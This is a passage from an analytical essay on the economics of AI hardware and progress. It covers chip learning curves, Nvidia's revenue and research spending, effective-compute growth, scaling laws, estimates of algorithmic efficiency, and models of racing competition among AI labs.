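The military lost this influence as other customers came to buy more chips than it did. By the mid-1980s the armed forces accounted for about 7 percent of American chip sales, and the Pentagon was running a special programme to get the advanced chips it wanted. According to Mowery, the programme lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives. Slomovic, writing while it was still running, thought it had met its early technical goals but found only one aircraft receiving the new chips. Intel had refused to take part, partly because security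 rules might have stopped it from selling what it developed to its much larger commercial market.

### Why a larger market gets better chips

Suppose a chip designed only for AI costs $1 billion more to develop than a general-purpose one, and buyers will pay enough extra to cover its higher manufacturing cost plus $2,000 per chip. The chipmaker has to sell 500,000 to break even. If it expects to sell 100,000, it would lose $800 million, so it won't develop the chip. If it expects to sell 5 million, it would gain $9 billion and could afford an even more specialised design. The same reasoning applies to factories, but the sums are larger. A leading factory cost about $200 million in 1988 and now costs $20 billion or more.

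Chips may also get cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. The usual formula for this learning curve is

*C* = *C*₀ × (*N* / *N*₀)^(−*b*), where *b* = −log₂(1 − *L*)

*C*₀ is the cost of a chip when the industry has made a total of *N*₀, and *C* is the cost when it has made *N*. *L* is the proportion by which the cost falls each time total output doubles. Tilton found that *L* was 20 to 30 percent for early semiconductor devices. If *L* is 25 percent, *b* is about 0.415, and a chip that costs $50 when the industry has made 100,000 will cost $37.50 after 200,000 and about $11.90 after 3.2 million.

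The prices in the table fit this well. Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 chips sold in 1962 and a total of 244 million by the end of 1968, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. The price fell by about 23 percent with each doubling.

The same curve gives a rough estimate of how much the government's orders lowered prices for other buyers. The government bought about three quarters of the 12 million chips made through 1965. If it had bought none and other buyers had bought the same number as they did, total output would have been two doublings smaller, and the average price in 1965 would have been about $14 instead of $8.33.

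This assumes that greater output made the chips cheaper. But cheaper chips also sell better, and scientific progress might lower costs however many chips the industry makes. If output doubles every year and outside research cuts costs by 25 percent a year, the data will fit a 25 percent learning curve perfectly, even if nobody learned anything by making chips.

Fairchild's experience with Apollo shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Its factory couldn't keep up with orders until an employee suggested growing special layers of silicon on the chips. The proportion of usable chips rose more than 25-fold, according to Laws. Others had recently developed the method for transistors, but the backlog of orders gave Fairchild an urgent reason to try it.

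The best evidence comes from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they were fighting, not because prices had fallen. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer attributed roughly half of the fall in American weapons costs to experience and half to progress that would have happened anyway. If the same was true of chips, they would have cost about $11 in 1965 without government orders.

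### From video games to neural networks

In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom ordered a set of chips from Intel. The project led to Intel's first microprocessor, a general-purpose processor on a single chip, which went on sale in 1971. Personal computers later created a huge market for microprocessors, and by the 1990s many PC owners wanted to play three-dimensional games.

A game running at 60 frames a second on an ordinary high-definition screen has to work out the colour of about 124 million pixels every second. The calculations are simple and mostly independent of one another, so a graphics processor, or GPU, does thousands of them at once. Neural networks also rely on huge numbers of simple calculations, mainly multiplying and adding, that a GPU can do at once.

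At first, researchers had to write their calculations as graphics operations to run them on a GPU. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, which let people program its GPUs for other purposes. Nvidia built the circuits CUDA needed into its gaming chips, so gamers helped pay for a feature that few of them used.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet to recognise objects in photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards (GPUs), which had launched at $499 each. In the field's main competition, the correct answer was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. The researchers had to split the network across the two cards because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, and they wrote that faster GPUs should improve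 their results.

Schmookler's theory explains the gaming card fairly well, since millions of people wanted better graphics. It doesn't explain why the card was available for AI, because hardly anyone was buying GPUs to train neural networks, and AI researchers benefited from gamers' demand instead.

Gaming brought in 56 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2016, and data centres brought in 7 percent. Data centres overtook gaming in mid-2020.

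### What AI buyers changed

Ordinary graphics calculations usually store each number in 32 bits, or binary digits. Neural networks can work nearly as well with much less precise numbers, which need smaller circuits and less memory. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. Training makes many tiny adjustments to a model, so it usually needs 16 bits for much of the work, though labs increasingly use 8. Inference can often use 4 bits, and Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, has circuits for 4-bit numbers.

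Inference depends heavily on fast memory, because the chip has to read all the model's parameters again for each new token. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If a model has 50 billion parameters of one byte each, an H100 can read them all at most 67 times a second, so it can't generate more than 67 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it does arithmetic. Storing each parameter in half a byte doubles the limit. AI chips therefore have stacks of memory beside the processor, and operators use each reading of the parameters to generate tokens for many users. Training uses each parameter for many examples at once, so it depends less on memory speed, but it needs a lot of memory to store intermediate results.

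The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips or more, which have to keep combining their results. If a chip spends a quarter of its time waiting for data, each calculation costs a third more. Nvidia now sells racks of 72 GPUs joined by fast links, which also help run models too large for one chip. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's networking revenue more than doubled, while its revenue from computing chips grew 56 percent, according to Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*. In *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, Blackwood (2026) considers links and packaging as important to chip designers as computing speed.

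Nvidia has also moved from releasing a new generation of chips roughly every two years to what it calls an "annual product cadence". Labs can use the newest chips for training and move older ones to inference. In November 2025, Nvidia said that even its Ampere chips, a design from 2020, were fully in use. But a yearly schedule gives each design less time to earn back its cost before a better one arrives, so it makes sense only in a very large market.

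### Customers that design their own chips

Some customers buy so much computing that they can justify designing their own chips. In 2013 Google's engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company might have to double its data centres. Google designed the TPU in response and began using it in 2015. The first version could only do inference, mostly with 8-bit numbers. Google's Norman Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2017 that it was about 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processor and Nvidia GPU they compared it with. Later versions could also train models. Amazon designed Trainium mainly for training but also uses it for inference, and Anthropic works with Amazon on future versions.

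Epoch AI estimates how much computing a dollar bought at the end of 2025, compared with an H100:

| Chip | Computing per dollar (H100 = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 |

This comparison favors Google and Amazon because it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, but uses customer prices for Nvidia. Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue. If that proportion holds for the GB300, the chip would score about 9 at production cost, well above either rival. Google probably saves more by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin than by having a better design.

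### Where the money paid to Nvidia goes

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion, or 93 percent. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent.

AI buyers have paid for a large increase in chip research. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter. Research made up nearly four fifths of these expenses in fiscal 2025, so it probably cost about $7 billion in the quarter. That is more than five times what Nvidia spent on research in all of fiscal 2016, but sales have grown even faster, so research has fallen from 27 percent of revenue to about 6 percent.

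Most of the extra money didn't go into research, though. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter and returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, about four times what it probably spent on research. If customers spent another $10 billion on its chips, Nvidia wouldn't necessarily do any more research, since it could already afford to.

Nvidia promises some of the money to its suppliers years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $279 billion in July 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*. They more than doubled in the last three months of that period, mainly because of orders for memory, which was in short supply. Memory makers can then expand based on Nvidia's forecast, which depends on what hyperscalers and labs expect to sell.

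### Has AI demand made computing cheaper faster?

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more computing each year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. It grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The estimate covers sales up to the end of 2025 and uses the speeds on chips' specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach.

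Quarterly spending on these chips grew about 16-fold over the same period, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, but there is no clear sign that this demand made price-performance improve faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning had earlier doubled about every 2.1 years, or grown 40 percent a year. The newer figure's uncertainty range runs from 36 to 66 percent, so the difference could be due to chance. Nvidia's best chips also show no clear change. The GB300 offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which also works out at roughly 49 percent a year.

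These comparisons miss some of what AI buyers gained. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed, so it leaves out the gains from shorter numbers. Epoch AI's newer measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. But a lab that can use the shorter numbers without harming its model gets twice as much work done.

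Prices also depend on competition. If Nvidia halved its prices, price-performance would double without any technical progress, and Nvidia would still keep about half of its revenue after production costs. Strong demand lets it avoid such a cut, so AI buyers may have kept the price of computing high while encouraging better designs.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly, and many people concluded that the methods were no good. Two decades later, GPUs ran them fast enough to be useful.

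Hooker worried that specialised chips would make this worse by favouring today's methods over others. Suppose a new method needs half as many calculations as the usual one, but existing chips do its calculations at a fifth of the speed. The new method would take two and a half times as long, and a lab that tried it would probably drop it. A chip designed for the new method might halve the cost of computing, but if the chip took $1 billion to develop, it would pay off only if buyers would otherwise spend more than $2 billion on computing that the new method could do. Such buyers are hard to find when the method looks slow.

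In 2019, Google's Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that capsule networks, an alternative way to recognise images, needed operations that GPUs and TPUs handled badly, so researchers struggled to test them on large problems. Capsule networks might not have won even on better hardware. The hardware lottery is hard to prove because nobody knows how well the losing ideas would have done.

GPUs are also flexible enough that researchers can sometimes adapt a new idea to them. Albert Gu and Tri Dao did this with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. For the second version, in 2024, they reworked the mathematics to rely on the large multiplications that AI chips do best, which made the central part of the model two to eight times faster. This is evidence against the strongest version of Hooker's worry, although they did it by making their method more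 like the ones the chips were built for.

A buyer willing to pay for unproven hardware could give other methods a better chance, as NASA and the Air Force did for integrated circuits. In 2017 DARPA began a five-year programme of about $1.5 billion to support new kinds of chips. That averages $300 million a year, which Nvidia now spends on research roughly every four days.

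## How much does AI capability rise when spending rises?

When a lab doubles its spending on computing, its models improve, but the size of the improvement depends on how it is measured. One useful measure is task length, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50 percent success rate. Figures in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) imply that a lab that doubled its computing for research and training could eventually build agents that handle tasks about 51 percent longer. If it also doubled its staff, the tasks could be about 85 percent longer. Both numbers are rough because several uncertain steps link spending to better models.

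### Effective compute

A lab can get more out of its computing by spending more, by using better chips or by using better methods and data. Researchers combine all three into effective compute, which is how much computing the lab would have needed to get the same result with an earlier year's methods:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

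Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. If last year's methods needed 300 units of compute and this year's need 100, efficiency has tripled. Despite the name, most estimates also include gains from better data.

Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year, and the computing power that a dollar buys has historically grown about 1.3-fold a year. A common estimate is that better algorithms triple effective compute each year. Multiplying the three rates gives growth in effective compute of about 6.6-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses higher rates for investment and hardware and gets 11.25-fold, which it rounds down to 10. The last row of the table covers the largest training runs, whose cost has grown 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

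| Yearly growth | Spending | Price-performance | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers, long-run hardware trend | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Hyperscalers, hardware trend since 2023 | 1.7 | 1.49 | 3 | 7.6 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 11.25 |
| Largest training runs | 3.5 | 1.49 | 3 | 15.6 |

In the second row, effective compute doubles about 2.9 times a year. Growth in spending accounts for about 0.8 of those doublings, or 26 percent, and algorithms account for more than half. For the largest training runs, spending accounts for 46 percent, so it contributes a larger share at the frontier than in the industry as a whole. This comparison assumes that the three factors are independent, which they may not be.

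The largest training runs can grow faster than the industry because a lab can give one run a larger share of its chips or run it for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. But a run of more than about nine months is probably a bad investment, since a lab that started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, labs will reach that limit around 2027.

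### Why the stock of compute grows faster than purchases

The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total could grow faster than sales because it was small when sales began rising rapidly.

Suppose data centres hold 10 units of compute, companies buy 20 more in the first year, and purchases then grow 2.5-fold a year. Over three years, the stock grows from 10 units to 30, 80 and then 205. It triples in the first year, then grows 2.7-fold and 2.6-fold, as its growth rate approaches that of purchases.

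By the same arithmetic, if companies kept buying 20 units a year and retired nothing, the stock would grow from 30 to 50 and then to 70. Labs could therefore keep training larger models for a while after spending stopped rising.

### The labs' share of the world's compute

Hyperscalers own most AI chips, but the labs that rent them are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take time to install.

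Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives later estimates for the same date: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for xAI. The total of 6.1 million is 38 percent of 16 million or 51 percent of 12 million. The five labs' share is therefore probably less than half, but not certainly, especially as the DeepMind estimate could be off by more than half a million in either direction. The rest of the world's compute runs recommendation systems, smaller labs' models and other workloads for cloud customers.

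OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Part of OpenAI's growth in 2025 therefore came from increasing its share of the total by about a third.

That can't go on for long. Epoch AI supposes that the top two labs together have 20 percent of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. After *t* years their share is

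20% × (4/3)^*t*

This comes to 27 percent after one year, 36 percent after two, 47 percent after three and 84 percent after five. It doubles in about two and a half years and would pass 100 percent before the end of the sixth year.

Once the labs can't take a larger share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the world's compute would have to grow that fast too. With chips improving 49 percent a year, the industry's capital spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of today's American economy. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise the labs' compute will keep growing, but more slowly.

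Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, much faster than hyperscalers' capital spending. But some of that money went on higher prices. The cost of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30 percent by May 2026, so a lab that tripled its spending would get only about 2.3 times as many hours.

### What scaling laws say

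Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past models, that predict how performance improves with compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, fell roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.05). Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, whether the lab's spending rises from $1 million to $10 million or from $100 million to $1 billion. Each further 11 percent cut therefore costs about ten times as much as the one before.

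Test scores follow a similar pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (a rise of 0.79 in log-odds). The next table applies this to an imaginary model that scores 50 percent and cost $10 million to train, with chip prices and methods held fixed.

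| Cost of training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| $10 million | 50.0% |
| $100 million | 68.8% |
| $1 billion | 82.9% |
| $10 billion | 91.5% |

The first extra $90 million buys about 19 points, and the last $9 billion buys less than 9. The last step can still be worth the money, because an insurer might have no use for a model that gets one claim in six wrong but rely heavily on one that gets only one in twelve wrong.

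Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute makes the tasks a model can handle 2.8 times as long, whether the model starts from one-minute or one-hour tasks. So the gains shrink when measured in test points but not in hours of work, which is closer to what customers pay for.

Mertens and colleagues also estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the leading models' performance came from compute, with the rest coming from methods shared across the field and each company's own techniques. Compute mattered much less away from the frontier. It explained only 32 percent of the differences among all 809 models, and even a single company's models could differ 41-fold in how efficiently they turned compute into test scores.

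The figure for the frontier may be too high. In the paper's data, the leading models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress added only a 7.5-fold gain. But according to Epoch AI, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would be less than 60-fold over two and a half years. One possible reason for the gap is that the leader in the paper's first period was Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4 was already on sale. With 60-fold growth in compute, shared algorithmic progress would account for about a third of the growth in effective compute, instead of a fifth. The data also end just as labs were starting to get large gains from training models to reason before they answer.

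### How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve?

The threefold figure for algorithms is the least certain number in the identity. Published estimates of the yearly gain include:

- 1.6-fold, from Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data.
- 2.7-fold, from a 2024 study of 231 language models that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites. The plausible range is 1.8 to 6.4, and the study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.
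- 3.5-fold, from Whitfill and colleagues, who worked backwards from task length. Their range is 2 to 37.
- 10-fold, the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. This includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent.
- 16- to 60-fold, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), for models from 2023 to 2025, also with post-training.

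The estimates differ partly because they count different things. MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, tracked the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Many of these models come from companies catching up with a leader, which can learn from the leader's published methods or from its model's answers. The estimate is therefore relevant to how quickly abilities spread, but a frontier lab has nobody to copy and should expect slower progress than it suggests. Gundlach's estimate is lower partly because it leaves out much of what labs do to improve their models.

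The rest comes from poor data. Labs often keep their training compute secret, and tests get too easy within a year or two, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods. The usual statistical method also assumes every lab has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made one well-known estimate up to nine times too high.

If algorithmic efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, effective compute at the hyperscalers' rate of spending grows about fourfold a year, and spending accounts for 38 percent of the doublings. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, effective compute grows 25-fold and spending accounts for 16 percent. Any estimate of how much AI progress comes from spending therefore depends on which rate of algorithmic improvement in this range is assumed.

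### Does better software need more compute?

Spending on compute may also improve algorithms, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with their spending on the training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
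| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent more than nine on experiments, generating training data and models it never released. Z.ai, a Chinese company that follows the frontier, spent about 12 percent on final runs, so it doesn't seem to have skipped most of the experiments by copying what works. MiniMax, another Chinese company that follows the frontier, spent a higher share on final runs, which fits with copying, but without its video models its share would also be about 12 percent.

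Labs evidently think experiments are useful, since they spend so much on them. But progress might not fall in proportion if they had less compute, because researchers could choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case in which AI does the research, and concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of compute wouldn't hold back progress.

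Compute may matter in a second way, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. Together, the improvements raised it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold that the researchers got by multiplying the separate gains.

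They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of neural network that transformers replaced, at several scales. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extending these trends to 2023's training runs and adding other gains from the literature, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement. Measured in doublings, 88 percent of it came from the switch to transformers and the discovery that labs had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

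If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from a couple of inventions whose benefits grew as labs spent more. The factors in the identity would then not be independent. A lab that stopped enlarging its training runs would also see its algorithms improve more slowly, so the simple split in doublings understates what spending contributes.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the conclusion depends on extending the trend by about five more orders of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too little data to check whether efficiency gains vary with scale, so it assumed they are the same at every scale. Better training data could also explain much of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3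 appeared almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain each year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, but Epoch AI points out that the two designs are not all that different.

### What would happen if compute growth slowed?

Whitfill and colleagues turned these ideas into a forecast. METR had found that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that task length depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. In the long run this gives

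growth rate of task length = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of research compute

A 1 percent rise in training compute increases task length by *γ* percent, where *γ* is about 0.454. A 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by *λ*/*β* percent, where *λ*/*β* is about 0.95 at OpenAI by one estimate. If compute grows half as fast, so does task length, and its doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen.

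The 51 and 85 percent figures come from a version of the model in which compute makes up a third of research effort and staff two thirds. Doubling compute alone multiplies task length by 2^(0.454 × (1 + 0.95 × 0.33)), or about 1.51. Doubling both compute and staff multiplies it by 2^(0.454 × 1.95), or about 1.85.

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, which imply that growth continues at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. They compared the result with a world in which the old trend simply continues:

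- Agents that succeed half the time at month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.
- Agents that succeed 80 percent of the time at month-long tasks arrive seven years later than they otherwise would.
- Agents that succeed half the time at week-long tasks arrive two years later.

A slowdown delays harder goals more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. If the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen, a goal three doublings away is reached 21 months late, and a goal six doublings away is reached 42 months late.

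The value of *γ* comes from only two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A line through 30 data points fit well across roughly a 10,000-fold range of compute, but the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top of that range. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that, the forecast delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

The biggest assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a runaway acceleration in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still slows growth in task length by about 45 percent, instead of 50. But if AI agents came to do most of the research, the number of effective researchers could grow much faster than the number of staff, and the delays could shrink or disappear.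 The forecast can't be checked yet because the projected slowdown starts in 2028.

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts an even longer delay because it considers only pre-training compute. It predicts that repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050, because funding can't keep rising at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Epoch AI's figures give nearly the same date. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If spending stayed flat after 2029 and chips kept improving 49 percent a year, another 10,000-fold increase would take 23 years. Better algorithms would still raise effective compute, and at threefold a year they alone would raise it 10,000-fold in a little over eight years.

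### Which gains came without more money?

Some large improvements needed no increase in training compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI (2025). The best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after a model's initial training.

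These gains still cost money. A reasoning model produces many more tokens before it answers, which shifts part of the spending from training to inference. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. The total cost of developing a model can therefore rise even if the training run stays the same size.

The clearest reductions in compute are for abilities that an earlier model already had. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on Mertens and colleagues' test fell 50-fold in about two years. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a similar test, although both took about the same compute to train.

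A company can save even more by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not enough to offset a rival's tenfold advantage in compute. Distillation also works less well in very small models. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 1.5 billion parameters, the score on a mathematics competition fell from 79.8 to 28.9 percent.

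Distillation is cheap for the company doing it because another company has already paid to train the stronger model. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If the leading labs spent less, their followers would have weaker models to learn from, so some of the progress that seems to happen without spending depends on what the leading labs spend.

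## Does competition make companies and states go faster than they would choose?

Competition can make companies go faster than they would if they chose a pace together. Two labs that both waited a year would save money and have more time to test their models, but a lab that waited alone would lose customers to the other. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading developer would lose more than twice as much market share if it paused alone for a year as it would if every developer of closed models paused.

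### Patent races

In a patent race, several firms try to make the same invention, and only the first to succeed gets anything. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm decides at the start how much to spend, and that spending more makes early success likelier without guaranteeing it. In the notation of Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a firm's expected profit is

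*xV* / (*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*)

*V* is the value of the prize and *r* is the yearly discount rate. The firm's speed is *x*, and a speed of 0.5 means it would take two years on average to succeed. *X* is the combined speed of all firms, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of going at speed *x*.

When a firm speeds up, it lowers its rivals' chances of winning, but it has no reason to care about their loss. Loury found that each firm therefore spends more than is best for society. Too many firms may also enter the race, because a newcomer's expected winnings come partly at the others' expense.

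Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 billion and the discount rate is 10 percent. A speed of 1 costs $20 billion, and the cost rises with the square of the speed. Each firm then chooses a speed of 0.79. Together they spend $24.9 billion, and one of them succeeds after about 8 months on average. If they coordinated, they would each choose 0.36, spend $5.3 billion in total and wait about 16 months. Even allowing for the delay, they would be $13.5 billion better off. This counts only the firms' gains. Counting users' gains would favor a faster pace, which is why Zhang and colleagues found that competing labs may release new models too seldom.

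Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) assumes instead that firms pay most of the cost as they go and stop paying when one of them wins. This change reverses one of Loury's results. Loury's firms pay everything at the start, and an extra rival makes each of them slow down because the money is less likely to bring in the prize. If firms pay as they go, an extra rival makes each of them speed up, because staying in a more crowded race is worth less compared with winning now.

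The table extends the example to five firms. In the pay-as-you-go version, a speed of 1 costs $40 billion a year, and there is no entry fee.

| | Paid at the start, 2 firms | Paid at the start, 5 firms | Paid as they go, 2 firms | Paid as they go, 5 firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of each firm | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| Expected spending per firm, $ billion | 12.5 | 7.8 | 16.3 | 8.8 |
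| Expected spending in total, $ billion | 24.9 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 43.8 |
| Average wait, months | 7.6 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

The two models disagree less than they seem to. Vickers points out that Loury's result concerns a lump sum paid at the start, while Lee and Wilde's concerns a yearly rate of spending. In both versions of this example, having more rivals raises total spending and brings the invention sooner, but reduces what each firm expects to spend. Firms that pay at the start choose a lower speed, while firms that pay as they go spend faster but for a shorter time.

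AI labs' compute commitments resemble Loury's lump sum, while their salaries and short-term compute resemble Lee and Wilde's running cost. Vickers tried combining the two and couldn't establish whether more rivals would make each firm do more or less research. Another well-funded lab would therefore probably speed up AI as a whole, but we can't tell from theory whether it would make OpenAI or Anthropic go faster.

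### Does AI have a single winner?

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of the theory, found that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the winner gets exclusive rights, but generally weakens it when others can use the same invention. So far, no AI lab has won anything as lasting as a patent, because a leading model soon loses customers to newer ones.

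AI competition may be more like a series of races than a single race. Gilbert discusses a model by Jennifer Reinganum in which each invention makes the last one obsolete. The current leader invests less than its challengers, because a new product would partly replace profits it already earns. Competition still drives progress in this model, but mostly through the companies that are behind.

How close the competitors are also matters. In one of Vickers's models, firms compete hard when they are level and ease off once one of them gets ahead. The three leading developers in Zhang and colleagues' data have about equal market shares, so Vickers would expect the fiercest race among them. But in simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert describes, a firm that is behind may work harder to catch up, while the leader relies on what it has already learned.

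A lab that automated its own research might gain a lead that nobody could close, leaving AI with a single winner. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that lab leaders seem to believe this, and that their belief affects behaviour even if it is mistaken.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which going too fast can cause a disaster, not just waste money as in a patent race. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus *s* builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

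Each team values the outcomes as follows:

- 1 if its own AI works
- 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's ability, including its own, each settles on

*s* = *μ* / (*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more

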